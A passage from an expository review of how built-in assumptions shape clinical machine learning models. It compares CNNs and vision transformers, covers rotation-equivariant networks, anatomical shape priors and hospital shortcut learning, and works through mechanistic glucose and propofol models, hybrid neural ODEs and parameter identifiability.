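Models that don't take a sequence as input can also do well. *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026) proposes summarising each measurement with a few statistics and feeding these to logistic regression or boosted trees. It cites a survey of intensive care research in which boosted trees often matched deep learning on public datasets.

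*Measurement-Triggered Channel Memories for Irregularly Sampled Clinical and Wearable Time Series* (2026) found that boosted trees with such summaries outperformed most published deep models on P19, a benchmark for predicting sepsis. But the study's own small network, with 63,000 parameters, had the highest published AUPRC under the standard test procedure. The network keeps a separate memory for each type of measurement and updates it only when a new value arrives. Remembering past values and the time between them improved results in all five splits of the data. The summaries therefore lose some information about time that a small model can recover.

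Summaries also worked when Pike trained models on Boston data and tested them on eICU. Adding summaries of how each measurement changed over time improved predictions with random forests and two types of boosted trees. With logistic regression, the error grew as Pike added more inputs, even though training penalised large weights. For plain models, whether the model is additive or allows interactions may matter more than a special treatment of time.

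## Anatomy and symmetry in medical imaging models

The pneumonia patient in the first example also had a chest X-ray, which a model receives as a grid of brightness values, perhaps 224 by 224 after shrinking. Designers can assume only that neighbouring pixels are related, which is as true of dog photographs as of lung X-rays. They can also assume that a pattern means the same thing at any angle, or go further and build in what a heart looks like. The stronger the assumption, the more patients may not fit it.

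### Convolution and vision transformers

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. A 3-by-3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring pixels by nine weights and adds up the results, then repeats this with the same weights at every other position. The filter has nine weights however large the image is. A layer that connected every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every pixel of an output of the same size would have about 2.5 billion weights.

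The saving depends on the assumptions that useful patterns are local and that a pattern should get the same response wherever it appears. If T shifts the image x and f is the convolution, then f(Tx) = T f(x), so the output shifts with the input, a property called translation equivariance. Later layers combine the outputs over larger areas, so a deep CNN can still relate distant parts of the image.

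A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token. Attention can relate any two patches from the first layer on. The model encodes every patch with the same weights, which gives it some of the parameter savings of convolution, but it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours and how much that matters.

*Pretrained ViTs Yield Versatile Representations For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2023) compared the two designs on five public datasets, training each model both from random weights and after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table shows results for one CNN (ResNet50) and one transformer (DeiT-S).

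| Images | Number | Measure | CNN from scratch | Transformer from scratch | CNN pretrained | Transformer pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 3,662 | Kappa | 0.849 | 0.687 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | AUROC | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | Sensitivity | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.810 | 0.844 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.762 | 0.801 | 0.794 |
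| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | AUROC | 0.943 | 0.921 | 0.960 | 0.964 |

Kappa measures agreement with experts beyond chance. When both models were trained from scratch, the CNN outperformed the transformer on all five datasets, with the largest gap on the smallest dataset. But the tasks and measures differ between datasets, and the researchers didn't test different amounts of training data from the same dataset, so the table doesn't show how many fewer images a CNN needs. They also tuned most training settings for CNNs. Pretraining on photographs removed nearly all of the difference, which suggests that the transformer had mainly lacked general knowledge about images.

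### Convolution after large-scale pretraining

The newest models are pretrained on far more data. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a CNN and a transformer on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources by training them to fill in hidden parts of the scans. The researchers then adapted both models to many tasks, including segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an organ or tumour. Segmentation is usually scored with Dice, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and expert areas divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1, or 100 points.

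The pretrained CNN did best across 34 segmentation datasets, scoring 1.9 Dice points higher than nnU-Net, a CNN that configures itself for each dataset and trains from scratch. None of the earlier pretrained models in the comparison beat nnU-Net. With 10 training scans, pretraining added about 3 points on average across six datasets. Convolution therefore still helped locate borders after pretraining on two million scans.

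For classification, the pretrained transformer had the best average rank over eight datasets. Pretraining raised its AUROC by 0.083 but made the CNN worse. Harsy and colleagues conclude that transformers are better for tasks that require an overall impression of the scan, but the evidence for this is weaker. CT-FM, an earlier convolutional model that was pretrained differently, had a mean AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.748 for the transformer. For chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) recommends a convolutional model, after tests that included two outside datasets. The type of pretraining seems to matter about as much as the architecture.

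Other recent comparisons of CNNs and transformers also show small or mixed differences. In *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026), a CNN beat three transformers, but the best transformer was close behind. The pretrained transformer in *MedDINOv3* (2025) beat nnU-Net by 2.6 and 5.5 Dice points on two organ datasets and roughly matched it on two tumour datasets. Without pretraining, transformers can still do badly. In *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget* (2026), Cortina Uribe, Poulsen and colleagues trained transformers to detect feeding tubes in radiotherapy scans from one Copenhagen hospital. AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 after pretraining on about 145,000 of the hospital's scans, and from 0.58 to 0.85 without it.

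Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared CNNs trained from scratch with DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on 142 million ordinary images, at outlining polyps in colonoscopy images, breast lesions in ultrasound and skin lesions in photographs. They adapted DINOv2 by training a number of weights equal to less than 3% of its total. DINOv2 scored higher than the CNNs on all eight outside test sets, by 0.008 to 0.107 in Dice. These sets are not fully independent, because one consists of images that also appear in another, and two skin sets come from the same archive as the training images.

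For polyps, the researchers also varied the number of training images. The table shows how much worse a CNN with residual connections (shortcuts between layers) performed than DINOv2.

| Training images | Dice deficit, same source | Dice deficit, outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| 326 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| 652 | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| 1,305 | 0.006 | 0.066 |

Two runs of the same configuration could differ by 0.013, so by 1,305 images the CNN had caught up on data from the training source, but not on data from other sources. This experiment compares pretraining with no pretraining as much as it compares transformers with CNNs. Harsy and colleagues held the architecture closer to constant. In seven tests on data from a different source, their pretrained CNN scored 74.9 Dice points, against 70.4 for the model trained from scratch. The pretrained model retained 88.8% of the score it had reached on data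 from the training source, and the model trained from scratch retained 87.4%. Pretraining mostly raised scores on both kinds of data and only slightly reduced the drop between them.

DINOv2 also missed some polyps entirely, which its average scores don't show. On one outside set of 380 polyp images, it found no polyp in ten, while the plain CNN marked something in every image. The missed polyps were mostly small. DINOv2 divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, so a polyp that fills 1% of the image covers only two or three patches. Kutlusan and Li think this explains the misses, though they didn't test it directly.

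### Slides can turn, chest films can't

A technician can place a piece of tissue on a glass slide at any angle, so rotating or mirroring the image of a tumour cell doesn't change the diagnosis. An ordinary CNN doesn't have this symmetry built in. It has to learn separate filters for an edge at each angle, or be trained on enough rotated copies of the images (data augmentation).

A rotation-equivariant CNN copies each learned filter at rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Adding mirror images gives eight copies. Each copy produces a map of the image, and if the slide turns by 90 degrees, the maps turn and swap places in a known order. Later layers preserve this order. To classify the whole image, the network averages over positions and orientations, which makes the output invariant, f(Tx) = f(x), where T is any of these transformations of the image x. To outline a tumour, it averages only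 over orientations, so the outline turns with the slide.

Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018), in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, compared an equivariant CNN with an ordinary one on lymph node slides. The two networks had about the same number of weights, and the ordinary one was trained on rotated and mirrored images. With all the training slides, the equivariant network found 84.0% of tumours and the ordinary one 81.7%, averaged over several allowed rates of false alarms. With an eighth of the slides, they found 60.7% and 55.4%.

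With half the slides, the equivariant network scored 81.5, nearly as high as the ordinary network with all of them. But with a quarter of the slides it scored 72.6, below the ordinary network's 80.0 with half. Building in symmetry therefore reduced the number of slides needed by at most about half, and usually by less. The margins of error were much wider than these differences.

The saving was larger for lung nodules. In *3D G-CNNs for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Winkels and Cohen (2018) classified small blocks of CT scans as nodules or false alarms. They trained on one collection of scans and tested on another, which is closer to external validation. They again trained the ordinary CNN with rotated and mirrored copies.

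| Training examples | Ordinary CNN | CNN with the 24 rotations of a cube |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.252 | 0.562 |
| 300 | 0.550 | 0.767 |
| 3,000 | 0.791 | 0.830 |
| 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.873 |

The equivariant network did about as well as an ordinary network trained on ten times as much data, though it did slightly worse at 300 and 3,000 examples. The label counts in the table are too low, because at every training size the researchers used another 8,889 labelled examples to decide when to stop training.

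The symmetry was only approximate. The scans had voxels (3D pixels) 2.5 times as long in one direction as in the other two, so tipping a filter onto its side doesn't correspond to a real rotation. With 30 examples, a network limited to rotations that fit such voxels scored only 0.398, against 0.562 for the cube version. With more examples, the two scored about the same. A slightly wrong prior therefore helped when data were very scarce, as the error formula predicts.

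Symmetry can also help transformers. *Equi-ViT* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer whose patch encoding uses ring-shaped filters, which look the same at every angle. On slides of nine types of colorectal tissue, rotating the images lowered an ordinary transformer's accuracy from 88.2% to 83.1% on average. Equi-ViT's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 86.8%, though it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary transformer on upright images. A CNN with similar filters and less than a twentieth of the weights scored 95.6% on upright images and 95.2% on rotated ones. None of the models had seen rotated images in training, which favours those with built-in symmetry, and none had the pretraining that helps transformers most.

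Even models pretrained on millions of tissue images can benefit from enforced symmetry. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) evaluates 16 models, nine of them pretrained on tissue images, and reports better classification after averaging a model's predictions over the eight rotated and mirrored views of an image. To save computation, the method can use the extra views only when the model is uncertain.

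The same constraint would be wrong for a chest film. The heart normally points to the patient's left, and in an upright patient, fluid collects at the bottom of the chest while free air rises. A network whose output is invariant to mirroring must give the same score to a normal film and to its mirror image, in which the heart points to the right. More training data can't change this, because the constraint is built into the network. A network that only reports whether pneumonia is present may lose little, but one meant to report which lung has collapsed couldn't tell left from right.

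Developers can unintentionally impose the wrong symmetry through augmentation. Matsoukas and colleagues describe flipping training images left to right and upside down for all their classification tasks, including the chest X-rays. Their labels didn't depend on the side, so the harm may have been small. Symmetry can also hold for part of an image but not the whole. Left and right aren't important in a small block of lung around a nodule, but they are in the chest as a whole.

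### Pulling an outline towards a plausible shape

Atlases are the oldest way to tell a program about anatomy. An atlas is a scan, or a set of scans, on which experts have outlined the organs. Software stretches it to fit a new patient's scan and carries the outlines over, so it assumes that the patient has the same organs in roughly the same places. A statistical shape model stores an average outline and the main ways in which outlines vary:

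shape = average + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ might make the heart longer and v₂ might make it wider. The program finds the values of b that best fit the scan, within limits that exclude unlikely shapes.

Neural networks can learn a shape prior during training. Oktay, Ferrante and colleagues (2017), in *Anatomically Constrained Neural Networks (ACNN)*, first trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an outline into a short code (64 numbers, for example) and reconstructs the outline from it. They then trained a segmentation network to minimise

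pixel error + λ₁‖f(ŷ) − f(y)‖² + (λ₂/2)‖w‖²

where ŷ is the predicted outline, y is the expert's, and f turns an outline into its code. The last term discourages large weights w and has nothing to do with anatomy.

The weight λ₁ sets how much training trades pixel accuracy for a better overall shape. Suppose one prediction has a pixel error of 0.20 but includes a stray region outside the heart, which puts its code at a squared distance of 0.5 from the expert's. Another has slightly ragged borders, with a pixel error of 0.22 and a squared distance of 0.1. The first has the lower total loss when λ₁ is below 0.05, and the second does when λ₁ is above 0.05. If λ₁ is very large, the network can miss details that the code doesn't include.

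The shape term compares each prediction with the same patient's expert outline rather than with an average heart. Its bias comes from f, which learned from past outlines which differences to encode. The term acts only during training, so when the network runs at another hospital, no shape check remains and λ₁ can't be adjusted there.

Oktay and colleagues tested the method with 1,200 MRI scans, using 900 for training and 200 for testing. Dice for the heart muscle was 0.773 without the shape term and 0.811 with it. Training on simulated breathing movement instead of adding the shape term gave 0.785, so better augmentation could provide some of the benefit. On ultrasound, with only 15 training sequences, Dice for the filled left ventricle was 0.906 with an ordinary CNN and 0.912 with the shape term. But the largest distance between the predicted and true surfaces fell from 11.9 to 7.0 mm on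 average. The shape term mostly prevented large stray errors where the image was poor. Neither experiment varied the number of training scans, so they don't show how much less training data a model would need with the shape term.

A penalty makes anatomically impossible shapes rarer but does not rule them out. *Cardiac MRI Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2019) describes networks that still produced segmentations with a right ventricle in two pieces or a left ventricle open to the outside of the heart. The paper adds a step after segmentation that eliminates such shapes while preserving overall quality. *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2020), the extended version, notes that earlier work had used only soft constraints. The guarantee is a hard constraint, and its value depends on which shapes its designers define as impossible.

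### Patients who don't match the atlas

Some patients have anatomy that is unlikely or impossible under a prior. The errors in this table follow from the assumptions and aren't measured rates.

| Patient | Assumption that fails | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| One kidney removed | There is a kidney on each side | Labels bowel or spleen as the missing kidney |
| Transplanted kidney | Kidneys lie beside the spine | Misses the new kidney, which surgeons usually place in the pelvis |
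| Born with a hole between the ventricles | A complete wall separates them | Draws muscle across the hole |
| Organs reversed left to right | The liver is on the right | Confuses liver and spleen |
| Large tumour | The atlas only needs stretching | Includes the tumour in an organ, or cuts off displaced tissue |
| Young child, adult atlas | Organs have adult proportions | Misplaces borders, or labels the large normal thymus as something else |

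Oktay and colleagues offer little evidence on patients whose hearts have an unusual structure. All 1,200 people in their MRI experiment were healthy. The ultrasound data included patients with enlarged hearts or damage from a heart attack, but these conditions change the heart's size and movement while leaving its parts in the usual arrangement. Success with these patients doesn't show that the prior would work for a child born with a single ventricle.

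An average score can hide the problem. Suppose a program outlines the left kidney with an average Dice score of 0.95 in patients who have one, but also draws one in the one patient in 200 who doesn't. That patient's score is 0 because the drawn kidney has nothing to overlap with. The overall average falls only to 0.945, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs. To find the error, researchers have to score patients with atypical anatomy separately.

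Dropping the explicit prior wouldn't necessarily help. A flexible network that has seen a left kidney in every training scan can learn from the data alone to expect one. Large pretrained models may have a similar bias because of how their developers select scans. Harsy and colleagues removed 99,716 scans that a program had flagged as failed reconstructions or as anatomically implausible. Most may have been faulty, but a filter like this could also remove scans of patients with unusual anatomy, and nobody has reported how many of those it removed. The researchers say their models' robustness to rare diseases has not yet been established.

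The most direct remedy for a segmentation network is to add patients with atypical anatomy to the training data, including the autoencoder's. Otherwise the autoencoder's code may be unable to represent their hearts, and the shape term would then barely distinguish a correct outline from a falsely normal one.

### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

A correct shape prior should help a segmentation network when the scanner changes, because a heart has the same shape on any machine even if the image's brightness and noise differ. But the prior constrains only the outlines the network draws. A classifier that predicts pneumonia risk directly from a chest X-ray draws no outline, so a shape prior doesn't constrain it, and it can use anything in the image that predicts the label.

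In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A model trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from the two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

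The AUROC of 0.931 was misleading even for the training hospitals. Tested on each separately, the model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score is higher because AUROC compares pairs of films, and about 73% of the pairs in the combined data match a pneumonia film from Mount Sinai with a clear film from the NIH. A program can rank all of those correctly by recognising the hospital. If it guesses on pairs from the same hospital, its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ignored the films and ranked patients only by hospital.

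The CNNs could easily have used such a rule. One trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Some clues were metal or printed markers that show which side is left, but many other regions of the film also indicated the hospital.

The researchers then drew new training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. With equal rates, the model performed similarly in Indiana and at the two training hospitals. With a tenfold difference, its AUROC rose on new films from the training hospitals but not on films from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the drop in AUROC alone, which could also come from different patients or labels.

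Training on data from a single region doesn't reliably prevent models from learning shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers had expected a single-region dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on one also did well on X-rays from the same source and poorly on X-rays from elsewhere.

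The priors described above offer little protection against hospital-specific cues. Zech and colleagues' models were convolutional, and a CNN can detect a metal marker as readily as a patch of pneumonia. Rotation symmetry removes only information that changes when the image turns, so a fully rotation-invariant network can still use the colour of a hospital's tissue stain.

Models pretrained at large scale also retain information about which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models pretrained on tissue slides and found that their embeddings predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When a classifier built on these embeddings got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of another type from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*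 (2025), embeddings from all but one of the ten models predicted the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy.

Researchers now measure this with a robustness index, which compares how strongly biology and hospital determine which images a model places close together. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models to weaken the hospital's influence and tested them on a benchmark of 28 biological classes from 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarises an earlier evaluation of 20 models, in which scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Performance still dropped between hospitals even when the researchers both standardised the stain colours and corrected the embeddings for hospital differences.

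## Physiological equations inside a model

A shape prior describes what an organ should look like in a single image. Designers can also build in equations for how the body changes over time, such as how quickly blood glucose falls after a dose of insulin. Researchers call such a prior mechanistic because it describes the process that produces the measurements. Glucose is a good example because its simplest equations are short and intensive care staff measure and treat it often.

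### One dose of insulin, minute by minute

The best-known equations are the minimal model, which the team of Bergman and Cobelli proposed in the early 1980s. *A critical review of mathematical models and data used in diabetology* dates the real start of glucose modelling to that work. In the form used by *Control of blood glucose induced by meals for type-1 diabetics*, the two equations are

dG/dt = −p₁(G − Gb) − XG + D

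dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃(I − Ib)

G is the glucose in the blood, dG/dt is its change per minute, and D is the glucose arriving from a meal. I is the insulin in the blood, and Gb and Ib are the patient's baseline levels of glucose and insulin. X is the action of insulin in the tissues, and it has its own equation because insulin has to leave the blood before it works. The constant p₁ sets how fast glucose returns to baseline without extra insulin, p₂ sets how fast insulin's action fades, and p₃ sets how strongly extra insulin builds that action up. The ratio p₃/p₂ is the patient's insulin sensitivity.

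The first term of the minimal model pulls glucose towards a default level, much like the decay in GRU-D. Unlike GRU-D, the minimal model also includes the effect of treatment.

Suppose the pneumonia patient has a glucose level of 175 mg/dL, has a baseline of 100 mg/dL and is not eating. An intravenous dose of insulin raises the insulin level by 100 µU/mL, and the extra insulin disappears at a rate of 0.1 per minute. The constants, invented for this example, are p₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.02 and p₃ = 0.00001.

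At first X is zero, so glucose falls by 0.01 × 75 = 0.75 mg/dL per minute, as it would without the dose, while X starts to rise by 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001 per minute. After 20 minutes, X is 0.0067 and glucose is 147 mg/dL. The first term now lowers glucose by 0.47 mg/dL per minute and the second by 0.98. A computer repeats this calculation in small steps.

| Minutes | Extra insulin in blood | Insulin action (X) | Glucose with the dose | Glucose without it |
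|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 175 | 175 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.0067 | 147 | 161 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.0037 | 110 | 141 |
| 120 | 0 | 0.0011 | 96 | 123 |

Insulin's action peaks at about 20 minutes, when most of the extra insulin has already left the blood. A flexible model would have to learn this delay from data.

The equations can also predict the effect of doses that nobody has tried. They predict that twice the dose would lower glucose to 86 after an hour. Boosted trees trained only on doses up to the first would predict 110 for both, just as they couldn't distinguish a lactate of 15 from one of 8. Extrapolation is the main attraction of mechanistic priors, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the equations.

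### From fixed equations to free ones

*Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of models between fixed equations and a free neural network. In the table, s is the state of the body (such as G and X), x is the inputs (such as food and insulin), m is the known physiology with constants β, and f is a neural network.

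| Model | Rate of change of s | What the model learns from data |
|---|---|---|
| Equations alone | m(s, x; β) | A few constants |
| Equations with learned parameters | m(s, x; β(t)) | How the constants change over time |
| Equations plus a correction | m(s, x; β) + f(s, x) | The constants and whatever the equations omit |
| Connections only | f(s, x), where each variable depends only on those that affect it in m | The form of every effect |
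| Free neural differential equation | f(s, x) | Everything |

Even the free version assumes that the state changes according to a rule, which a program can apply in small steps, as in the insulin example.

The models in between are hybrids. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) lists several names for them, including universal differential equations and mechanistic neural ordinary differential equations (ODEs). Zou and colleagues use "mechanistic neural ODEs" only for the version that keeps the connections.

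### What equations add to an ordinary forecast

Qian, Zame and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Expert ODEs into Neural ODEs*, built a hybrid model for COVID-19 patients in Dutch intensive care units, some of whom received the steroid dexamethasone. Their equations describe the drug's concentration in the blood and in the lungs, the amount of virus, and two kinds of immune response. Hospitals don't routinely measure most of these, so the researchers added further hidden variables governed by a neural network and trained a second network to translate all the hidden variables into 27 ordinary measurements.

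They had 2,097 eligible patients and used 1,000 for testing. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) for predictions over the next 24 hours.

| Model | 100 training patients | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert equations, without the extra hidden variables | 0.718 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.713 |
| Free neural differential equation | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| Best of the seven alternatives at each size | 0.662 | 0.649 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
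| Hybrid | 0.633 | 0.605 | 0.529 | 0.511 |

With 250 patients, the hybrid did about as well as the best alternative with 1,000. The result for 100 patients means little, because the reported standard deviations are almost as large as the errors.

The hybrid's lead grew from 0.044 at 250 patients to 0.088 at 1,000, although a prior that only reduces noise should matter less as data accumulate. A correct prior can keep its advantage, as rotational symmetry did for molecules, but the hybrid's other design choices may also have helped. All the patients came from one Dutch database, so this was not external validation.

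Equations added much less in *PhysioSeq2Seq* (Tran, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model to predict glucose up to four hours ahead, using data from 348 people with type 1 diabetes, and tested it on 74 others from the same US exercise study. For each forecast, they picked the one of 300 versions of a ten-variable set of equations that best fitted the last three hours of data. They then fed its hidden variables, such as the amount of sugar still in the gut, into a recurrent network.

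| Model | RMSE at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | RMSE at 4 hours (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading carried forward | 26.1 | 69.4 |
| Best-fitting equations alone | 27.7 | 87.6 |
| Network that reuses its own predictions as input | 24.8 | 61.5 |
| Network that predicts all four hours at once | 22.5 | 54.8 |
| The same network with the equations' hidden variables | 21.7 | 54.1 |

The equations alone did worse than assuming that glucose wouldn't change. The comparison put them at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran them assuming no more meals or extra insulin doses and started them from a crude estimate of the body's state. Still, the hidden variables reduced the network's error at four hours by only 0.7 mg/dL, while predicting all the values at once reduced it by 6.7 mg/dL.

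Tran and colleagues suggest that physiology also limited the largest errors. On the 100 hardest cases, the RMSE was 183.8 with the hidden variables and 203.5 for the network that reuses its own predictions. But the network that predicts everything at once reached 184.8 without any physiology. According to the paper, the 300 versions were fitted to data from all 497 study participants, which would include the test group.

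### Usual treatment and changed treatment

The models in these two studies predicted outcomes under the treatment patients actually received. A doctor choosing a dose needs to know what would happen under different doses. A model that predicts well under the treatment received can still be useless for this choice, because staff and patients choose doses for reasons that also affect the outcome.

Zou and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example in which y behaves like glucose, x₁ like carbohydrate and x₂ like insulin:

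dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂

Because people take insulin with meals, the researchers made insulin (x₂) almost exactly 1.5 times food (x₁). Their combined effect on glucose, x₁ − x₂, is then about −0.5x₁. But −2x₁ + x₂ is also about −0.5x₁, so a model in which food lowers glucose and insulin raises it fits the data just as well. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, which would appear only when someone took insulin without eating.

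Zou and colleagues tested hybrid models on real data from 143 exercise sessions by 78 people with type 1 diabetes, predicting glucose for the 30 minutes after exercise. Their baselines included a detailed glucose simulator with over 30 variables, a free neural differential equation, recurrent networks and a transformer. The hybrids generally had lower errors than either the simulator or the flexible models.

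The researchers then tested whether each model could predict which of three changes, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, would lead to the highest glucose. Guessing is wrong two thirds of the time, and most of the hybrids and flexible models did no better. The hybrids had kept the connections between variables, but often not the direction of the effects.

Adding a penalty for choosing the wrong option greatly reduced these mistakes, and the hybrids' forecasts stayed about as accurate over a wide range of penalty weights. The correct answers came from medical knowledge, since nobody can observe the same person after three different meals. The researchers didn't test the models on another population.

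*Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) compared the two tasks on 100 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes. Its model is a flexible network with an optional penalty for responses to food or insulin that have the wrong sign or an implausible size. The other models in the table were trained with Zou and colleagues' ranking penalty. The direction and ranking scores measure how consistently predictions change correctly when doses change, and the best score is 1.

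| Model | RMSE at 2 hours (mg/dL) | Direction | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their network, no penalty | 18.3 | 0.478 | 0.002 |
| Their network, full penalty | 24.9 | 0.938 | 0.918 |
| Recurrent network | 13.1 | 0.899 | 0.803 |
| Model built on the Hovorka glucose equations | 19.4 | 0.762 | 0.609 |
| Free neural differential equation | 18.6 | 0.883 | 0.765 |

The penalty worsened the network's ordinary forecasts but greatly improved its responses to changed doses. Developers who compared only forecast errors would have chosen the version without the penalty.

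The model built on the Hovorka equations did worse than the free neural differential equation on all three measures, although both used the same weight for the ranking penalty. This may be partly because the simulated patients follow a different set of equations. Putting physiology into a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will predict sensible responses to treatment.

Tests of direction and ranking are also weaker than tests of accuracy. With a simulator, researchers could rerun the same virtual patient with a different dose and measure the error in the predicted glucose. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues note that their scores don't measure this error, and they leave validation on real patients to future work.

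Hospitals can treat the same condition differently. Suppose hospital A starts insulin at a glucose of 150 and hospital B at 200. A model trained at A to predict what follows a glucose of 175 has partly learned A's insulin policy. An equation with the dose as an input can account for the difference, because a unit of insulin has the same effect on a patient whichever hospital's policy led to it. The equation can't correct for differences in how the hospitals measure glucose or how their patients respond to insulin.

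### Patients unlike those in the training data

Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, tested how well hybrids extrapolate, using the anaesthetic propofol. Their model keeps the effect of the drug separate from everything else:

rate of change = (known physiology + correction) + (known drug effect + correction) × dose

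The known part describes how propofol moves between the blood, muscle and fat, and from the blood to the brain. Its constants come from the Schnider model, which researchers fitted to 24 healthy adults and which some infusion pumps use to calculate doses. Meir and colleagues took the age, sex, height and weight of 12,155 Boston patients from MIMIC-IV and simulated their drug levels with the Eleveld model, a later model based on about 1,000 people. They then used each model they were testing to find the dose that would bring the simulated brain concentration closest to a target.

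The training data excluded everyone over 60 or with a body mass index above 30. For patients like those in training, the free neural differential equation chose the best doses. For older or heavier patients, the hybrid did best. For patients who were both, the free model did worst, behind even the uncorrected equations.

The imperfect prior helped only where relevant training data were lacking, as the error formulas predict. Developers who tested only on patients similar to those in the training data would have picked the flexible model.

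The test was favourable to the hybrid because the Eleveld model also divides the body into compartments, so the hybrid's known part had roughly the right structure. The outcomes were simulated and the patients came from one hospital, so the test measured extrapolation to new kinds of patients rather than providing external validation. Meir and colleagues also assume that doctors fix the doses in advance, but intensive care staff usually adjust sedatives and insulin to the patient's response.

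The experiment also did not test whether equations from healthy volunteers hold in critically ill patients. It changed age and weight, but not blood flow to the liver, fluid in the tissues or kidney function, all of which can alter how the body handles a drug. The glucose studies by Tran and colleagues and Zou and colleagues have a similar gap, since their participants were well enough to exercise at home. A correction network could learn how critically ill patients differ from intensive care data, but there may be too few patients with a rare condition.

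### Causes that the equations leave out

The minimal model has no term for steroids, infection or exercise. Zou and colleagues list stress, hormones, sleep and activity among the influences that glucose simulators omit or treat as constant. Even their detailed simulator sometimes ranked the options wrongly because it lacked some effects of exercise.

A missing cause can distort the constants as well as the forecast. Suppose the pneumonia patient starts a steroid that adds 0.5 mg/dL of glucose per minute. With p₁ = 0.01, glucose without extra insulin now settles at 150 instead of 100. A program that fits the minimal model to these readings can match them perfectly by setting the baseline Gb to 150, since

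−0.01(G − 100) + 0.5 = −0.01(G − 150)

The forecasts stay accurate as long as the patient is on the steroid. When doctors stop it, the patient's glucose falls back towards 100 while the model still predicts 150. A doctor who relied on the model could give too much insulin and cause dangerously low glucose.

A correction network can learn the steroid's effect if the record includes the drug and enough patients received it. Otherwise, it can only adjust to recent glucose readings, so its corrections will lag whenever the cause changes. Hospitals may also differ in how they use steroids, so a baseline that includes their effect at one hospital would be wrong at another.

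### Constants that the data can't identify

A parameter is identifiable if only one value fits the data, given perfect measurements. In the insulin example, suppose the hospital measures glucose but not insulin. The extra insulin disappears at a rate of 0.1 per minute and its action fades at 0.02 per minute. If we swap these two rates, X and therefore glucose stay the same at every minute. The insulin left in the blood after 20 minutes would change from 14 units to 67, but without insulin measurements we can't tell which pair of values is right, so neither rate is identifiable.

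Swapping the rates does no harm while the model only forecasts glucose for this patient. It causes an error if a developer adapts the model to patients with kidney failure, who clear insulin more slowly, by halving the clearance rate. The developer would then change 0.02 to 0.01 instead of 0.1 to 0.05, and the model would produce the wrong glucose curve.

Other unidentifiable constants matter directly for treatment. The βIG model adds the growth of the pancreatic cells that make insulin. *Achieving Occam's razor* cites earlier work showing that glucose readings alone can't determine both insulin sensitivity and insulin secretion in this model. *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability of biological models* describes a case in which insulin sensitivity halves, the pancreas adapts, and glucose then follows exactly the same curve as before. But the equations imply that a given dose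 of injected insulin would initially have only half as much effect. A model could therefore forecast glucose after meals perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of two about the initial effect of injected insulin.

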